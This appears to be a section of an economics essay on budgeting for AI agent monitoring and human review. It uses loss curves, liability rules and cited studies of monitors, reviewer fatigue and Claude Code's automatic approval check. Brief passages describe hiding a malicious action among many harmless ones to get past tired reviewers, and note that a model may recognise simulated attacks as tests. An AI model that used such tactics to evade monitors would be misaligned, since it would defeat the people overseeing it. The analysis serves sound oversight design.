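*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of the economy on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. Agents will therefore be able to do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect verification, rather than intelligence, to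 limit how much useful work the economy gets from agents.

AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Longer tasks take longer to check, but competition pushes companies to use the results anyway, and part of the risk falls on other people. Automation may also leave fewer people able to check this work in the future, because people often become experts by doing the routine work that agents now take over.

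Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on how much of the checking people have to do. OpenAI's coding monitor produced roughly one moderate alert for every 20,000 records, if "tens of millions" of records means 20 million. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate in Hall and Thompson's experiment, the same records would have produced a million false alarms. At $10 per alert, human checking would be a minor cost in the first case and $10 million in the second. Since nobody knows how much harm OpenAI's monitor missed, its low number of alerts doesn't refute the argument.

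Using AI can also make human checking cheaper. If each transcript from the Hugging Face breach had a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. At $60 an hour, that would cost $3.9 million, nearly ten times what METR spent on AI for the investigation.

But METR's investigators could not check everything the AI told them. They warned that it might have made errors they missed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the models share blind spots.

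Monitors of different kinds may share fewer blind spots than monitors of the same kind. When Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, the scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it cost less. AI checking AI can therefore provide protection, although this evidence comes from conversations about weapons rather than agents' actions.

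People still have to measure how good the automatic monitors are. An operator needs about 250 known harmful events to estimate a detection rate of around 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, and this number doesn't depend on how many actions its agents take. If one record in 1,000 contains such an event, people would have to read about 250,000 randomly chosen records to find 250, which would cost $2.5 million. Simulated attacks are much cheaper, but a model may recognise them as tests.

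A large developer could afford that study, but most companies that rent agents could not. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good. Measuring the detection rate of a widely used monitor would be a good candidate for this treatment, because many operators could use the result, as long as their agents did similar work.

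## One AI agent's monitoring budget under each rule

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that takes a million actions a year at a cost of $1 each. Without monitoring, the agent's mistakes would cost the company an average of $200,000 a year and outsiders $800,000, so the external-loss ratio, γ, is 4. These hypothetical numbers show how much the rules' budgets can differ on the same facts, not what a real operator should spend.

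The example also needs a curve for how loss falls as spending rises. If the expected loss is *E* and the company spends *z* on monitoring, let the remaining loss be

*E*/(*αz* + 1)

with *α* = 0.00002. Spending $50,000 then halves the loss, $100,000 cuts it to a third and $150,000 cuts it to a quarter. The next dollar prevents exactly a dollar of loss when

*z*\* = (√(*αE*) − 1)/*α*

If *αE* is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

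This curve is a simple case of the first of Gordon and Loeb's two formulas. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the same family of curves for AI companies' safety spending, but bases it on how errors fall as developers train a model on more safety data. That is a reason to expect returns to diminish this way for training, but not necessarily for monitoring. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, and the example here is no better suited to catastrophes.

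### The budgets

The table gives the budget under each rule and the loss that would remain, counting everyone's losses.

| How the company sets its budget | Budget | Loss that remains | Budget plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost-benefit, counting only its own losses | $50,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| 37% of its own expected loss | $73,600 | $404,600 | $478,200 |
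| Liability for half of outsiders' losses | $123,200 | $288,700 | $411,900 |
| Cost-benefit, counting everyone's losses | $173,600 | $223,600 | $397,200 |
| Fixed share of 20% of running cost | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | $337,300 | $129,100 | $466,400 |
| 37% of everyone's expected loss | $367,900 | $119,700 | $487,500 |

The best budget for society is $173,600, because it gives the lowest total in the last column. A company that counts only its own losses spends $50,000, which leaves society $152,800 a year worse off. The last dollar it spends reduces its own losses by one dollar and total losses by five. Raising its budget to $173,600 would reduce outsiders' losses by $221,100 but leave the company $68,300 worse off.

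The gap could be larger in practice, because the curve assumes that monitoring reduces the company's losses and outsiders' losses by the same percentage. A monitor designed to catch wasted spending, for example, might halve the company's losses but barely reduce outsiders' losses.

Like the judgment-proof firm, the company may keep running an agent that does more harm than good. If this agent earned $1.2 million a year and benefited nobody else, the company would profit by $50,000 with a $50,000 monitor. But even with the best monitoring budget, the agent would cost the company and everyone else combined almost $1.4 million.

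In the two 37 percent rows, the company uses the Gordon-Loeb ceiling as a spending target. For this curve, the best budget is never more than 25 percent of the expected loss, so the ceiling is always too high as a target. A company that spent 37 percent of everyone's expected loss would spend $194,300 more than the best amount and prevent only $104,000 more harm. But a spending limit of 37 percent of the company's own expected loss would stop it at $73,600, less than half of the best budget.

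### Liability, the fixed share and disproportion

Under full liability, the company would budget $173,600, the same as under the cost-benefit rule for everyone. If the company expects to pay for only half of outsiders' losses, it spends $123,200. Society is then $14,700 worse off than at the best budget, a loss about 90 percent smaller than with no liability.

That result depends on the smooth curve. In the earlier example with three separate monitoring steps, the company would not buy the second scan unless it expected to pay at least 72 percent of outsiders' losses. The reason the company pays only half also matters. If the unpaid half comes from a rare accident that would bankrupt it, the company might choose a monitor that catches only smaller accidents.

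In the table, the fixed share of 20 percent, the same percentage as OpenAI's rough estimate of its monitoring overhead, costs society only $2,800 more than the best budget. This is a coincidence, because a budget of $200,000 is exactly right for this monitor when the expected loss is $1.25 million, and the expected loss in this example is close to that.

With a disproportion factor of 3, the company spends $163,700 more than the best cost-benefit budget and prevents another $94,500 of harm. Most of that benefit goes to outsiders, who never agreed to the risk, so a supporter of the rule could accept the extra cost. However, 3 is HSE's factor for workers, and its factors of 2 and 10 for the public would give budgets of $266,200 and $657,100.

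The budget also depends on which losses the factor multiplies. The $337,300 figure comes from tripling all losses, including the company's own. If the factor is meant only to protect outsiders, and so triples only their losses, the budget falls to $310,600.

### If the harm is ten times smaller or larger

HSE advises operators to vary the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis, particularly when they use it to show that they needn't do more. The next table varies the expected loss and keeps the monitor and the running cost the same. It shows how much worse off society would be under each rule than with the best budget.

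| How the company sets its budget | Expected loss of $100,000 | Expected loss of $1 million | Expected loss of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only its own losses | $8,600 | $152,800 | $483,200 |
| Liability for half of outsiders' losses | $4,600 | $14,700 | $46,400 |
| Fixed share of 20% | $128,600 | $2,800 | $835,800 |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | $21,900 | $69,200 | $218,800 |

If the harm is a tenth as large, the best budget falls to $20,700, while the fixed share stays at $200,000. Under the fixed share, the company spends $200,000 to prevent $80,000 of loss, which is worse than not monitoring. If the harm is ten times as large, the best budget is $657,100, and the fixed share leaves $2 million of expected loss.

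The company that counts only its own losses spends nothing when the harm is small, because the first dollar would save it only 40 cents. This does little damage, since the best monitoring budget is only $8,600 better than spending nothing. Ignoring outsiders' losses is a much bigger mistake when the agent can hurt them badly.

The company may also be wrong about the harm. If its estimate is *F* times the true expected loss, its mistake costs society

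√(*E*/*α*) × (√*F* + 1/√*F* − 2)

as long as the estimate is high enough for it to buy some monitoring. This is the same whether the estimate is too high or too low by a given factor. When the true expected loss is $1 million, an estimate that is double or half the truth costs $27,100, and one that is wrong by a factor of three costs $69,200. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the cost is $330,600. A rough estimate is therefore much better than none, provided it includes outsiders.

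The same calculation shows when a disproportion factor of 3 would correct for a company's optimism. If the company estimates an expected loss of $1 million, the factor does better than the ordinary cost-benefit rule only if the true expected loss is above $1.73 million. If the true figure is $3 million, the factor gives exactly the right budget.

### If the monitor is weaker or stronger

The best budget also depends on *α*, which measures how effective the monitor is. If *α* is 0.000001 instead of 0.00002, the first dollar spent prevents one dollar of loss and every later dollar prevents less, so no amount of spending on this monitor saves more than it costs, even though the agent still does $1 million of harm a year.

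Under the fixed share, the company would still spend $200,000 to prevent $166,700 of loss. Under a disproportion factor of 3, it would spend $732,100 to prevent $422,600. With a monitor this weak, the company should look for another way to reduce the harm, such as giving the agent fewer permissions, or stop running the agent.

Making the monitor ten times as effective also reduces the best budget, from $173,600 to $65,700, and lowers the remaining loss to $70,700. As with the earlier curve, the best budget is largest for a moderately effective monitor. It peaks at $250,000, when *α* is 0.000004 and the monitor prevents half of the harm.

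The company can estimate *α* from a trial. If spending *z* prevents a share *d* of the harm, then

*α* = *d*/[(1 − *d*)*z*]

If a $50,000 monitor prevents 80 percent of the harm, *α* is 0.00008 and the best budget is $99,300. The company can check the curve by testing the monitor at $100,000, where it should prevent about 89 percent. If the result is very different, the curve has the wrong shape and the company shouldn't use it to set the budget.

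### How many actions a person should review

Part of the budget may pay for people to approve actions before the agent takes them. In Darapaneni and colleagues' formula, the average cost per action is again

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share left unreviewed, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the harm per unreviewed action before errors spread, and *β* the rate of spread.

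If nobody reviews anything, *a* is 1 and the average harm is *h*(1 + *β*), which has to equal $1 in this example. With *β* at 1.5, *h* is therefore 40 cents. Suppose a review takes one minute of a $60-an-hour employee's time, so *c* is $1. The best share to leave unreviewed is

*a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*) = 0.60/1.20 = 50%

The company pays $500,000 for reviews and $350,000 of harm remains. The total, $850,000, is $150,000 less than it would be if the company reviewed everything or nothing. If the company counts only its own losses, *h* is 8 cents and the company reviews nothing.

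### When reviewers miss errors

The formula assumes that a reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only a share *d*, the share of errors that get through is *u* = 1 − *d*(1 − *a*), and the cost per action becomes

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *hu*(1 + *βu*)

When *d* is 1, *u* equals *a* and this is the original formula.

The correction is easiest to see when errors don't spread, so that *β* is zero. A review then costs *c* and prevents *dh* of harm on average, so full review pays only if *dh* exceeds *c*. The original formula requires only that *h* exceed *c*. Suppose an unreviewed action does $5 of harm on average, a review costs $1, and reviewers catch 10 percent of the errors. Under the original formula, every action should be reviewed, but each $1 review prevents only 50 cents of harm on average.

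Real detection rates can be that low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected the actions of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, whereas an automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

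Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they might have been less careful than people with something to lose. But Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97 percent of these requests, which is consistent with many people approving them out of habit.

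In the example, errors do spread, so catching them is worth more. The first review prevents *dh*(1 + 2*β*) of harm, or $1.60 times the detection rate. At $1 per review, reviewers must catch at least 62.5 percent of errors for any review to be worth its cost. At the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, the first review would prevent about 22 cents of harm. If reviewers catch 80 percent, the company should review 36 percent of actions, which saves about $51,000 instead of $150,000.

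Even this correction treats *d* as fixed, but *d* may fall as reviewers get more work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable. In the simulation, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, compared with 42 percent when an automatic check sent the reviewer only 64 percent of the actions. The 42 percent includes dangerous actions that were never sent to the reviewer. These numbers come from an assumed pattern of fatigue, not from observing people, but Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that detection falls during a session.

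An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among many harmless ones. In the same simulation, a system that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A system that sent 26 percent for review let no malicious actions through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones.

### Choosing 8,000 actions out of a million

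Under the targeting rule, the company asks which actions a person should review rather than what percentage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents using its models and found that 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model judged each action without seeing the whole task. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the percentage could be quite different for another kind of agent.

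If 0.8 percent of the company's actions are irreversible, that is 8,000 a year. Suppose they cause 80 percent of the harm, or $100 each on average, and errors don't spread. The other 992,000 actions then cause about 20 cents of harm each. A careful review takes ten minutes and costs $10, so it can't be worthwhile for those actions even if the reviewer catches everything. It is worthwhile for the irreversible ones if the reviewer catches more than 10 percent of the harm.

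| What people review | Cost | Harm prevented if they catch 80% | Harm prevented if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million actions | $10 million | $800,000 | $136,000 |
| 8,000 actions chosen at random | $80,000 | $6,400 | $1,100 |
| The 8,000 irreversible actions | $80,000 | $640,000 | $108,800 |

The company would have about 32 irreversible actions to review each working day, which would take one person under five and a half hours. At the 5 percent detection rate of tired testers, however, even these reviews would prevent only $40,000 of harm, less than they would cost. The company should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it hires more of them.

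Targeting can also bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's. If the company's own losses are also concentrated in the irreversible actions, each one costs it $20 on average. With an 80 percent detection rate, a $10 review saves the company $16, so it would pay for all 8,000 reviews even if it had no liability to outsiders.

The main assumption is that these 8,000 irreversible actions cause most of the harm. If they cause only 5 percent of it, or $6.25 each, a $10 review costs more than the harm it could prevent. At an 80 percent detection rate, the reviews break even when the actions cause 10 percent of the harm. The company needs some evidence that the share is above 10 percent, but it doesn't need an exact figure.

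### Finding the actions to review

Monitoring also requires picking out the risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of its automatic check did this. That version allowed edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without checking them. A fast filter examined everything else, and a slower check with more reasoning examined only what the filter flagged.

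The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of a set of 52 dangerous actions from real use. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

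For a million mostly harmless actions, the slower check avoids about 81,000 false alarms. If the missed actions are as harmful as the rest, it also lets through another $104,000 of harm, so it is worth using only if each false alarm costs more than about $1.28. If the company counts only its own losses, it will use the slower check whenever a false alarm costs more than 26 cents. Whose losses the company counts therefore affects how it sets up its monitor as well as how much it spends. Both thresholds are very rough because the difference in missed actions is only about five cases out of 52.

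If the full check were used to select irreversible actions for human review and missed 17 percent of them, the reviews in the table would prevent about $531,000 of harm instead of $640,000. A false alarm rate of 0.4 percent would add about 4,000 reviews at a cost of $40,000, but targeted review would still be well worth its cost.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting a separate level of review for each class of action. The law may require a person to decide some cases, whatever the review costs. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with the automatic check on.

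People may also review an agent's work better if they review fewer, larger decisions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39 percent of the plans its coding agent proposed but only 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. This suggests that users read plans more carefully. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous mistakes more often, because they can also reject a plan when they prefer another approach. The company could test whether an hour spent reviewing plans prevents more harm than an hour spent approving commands.
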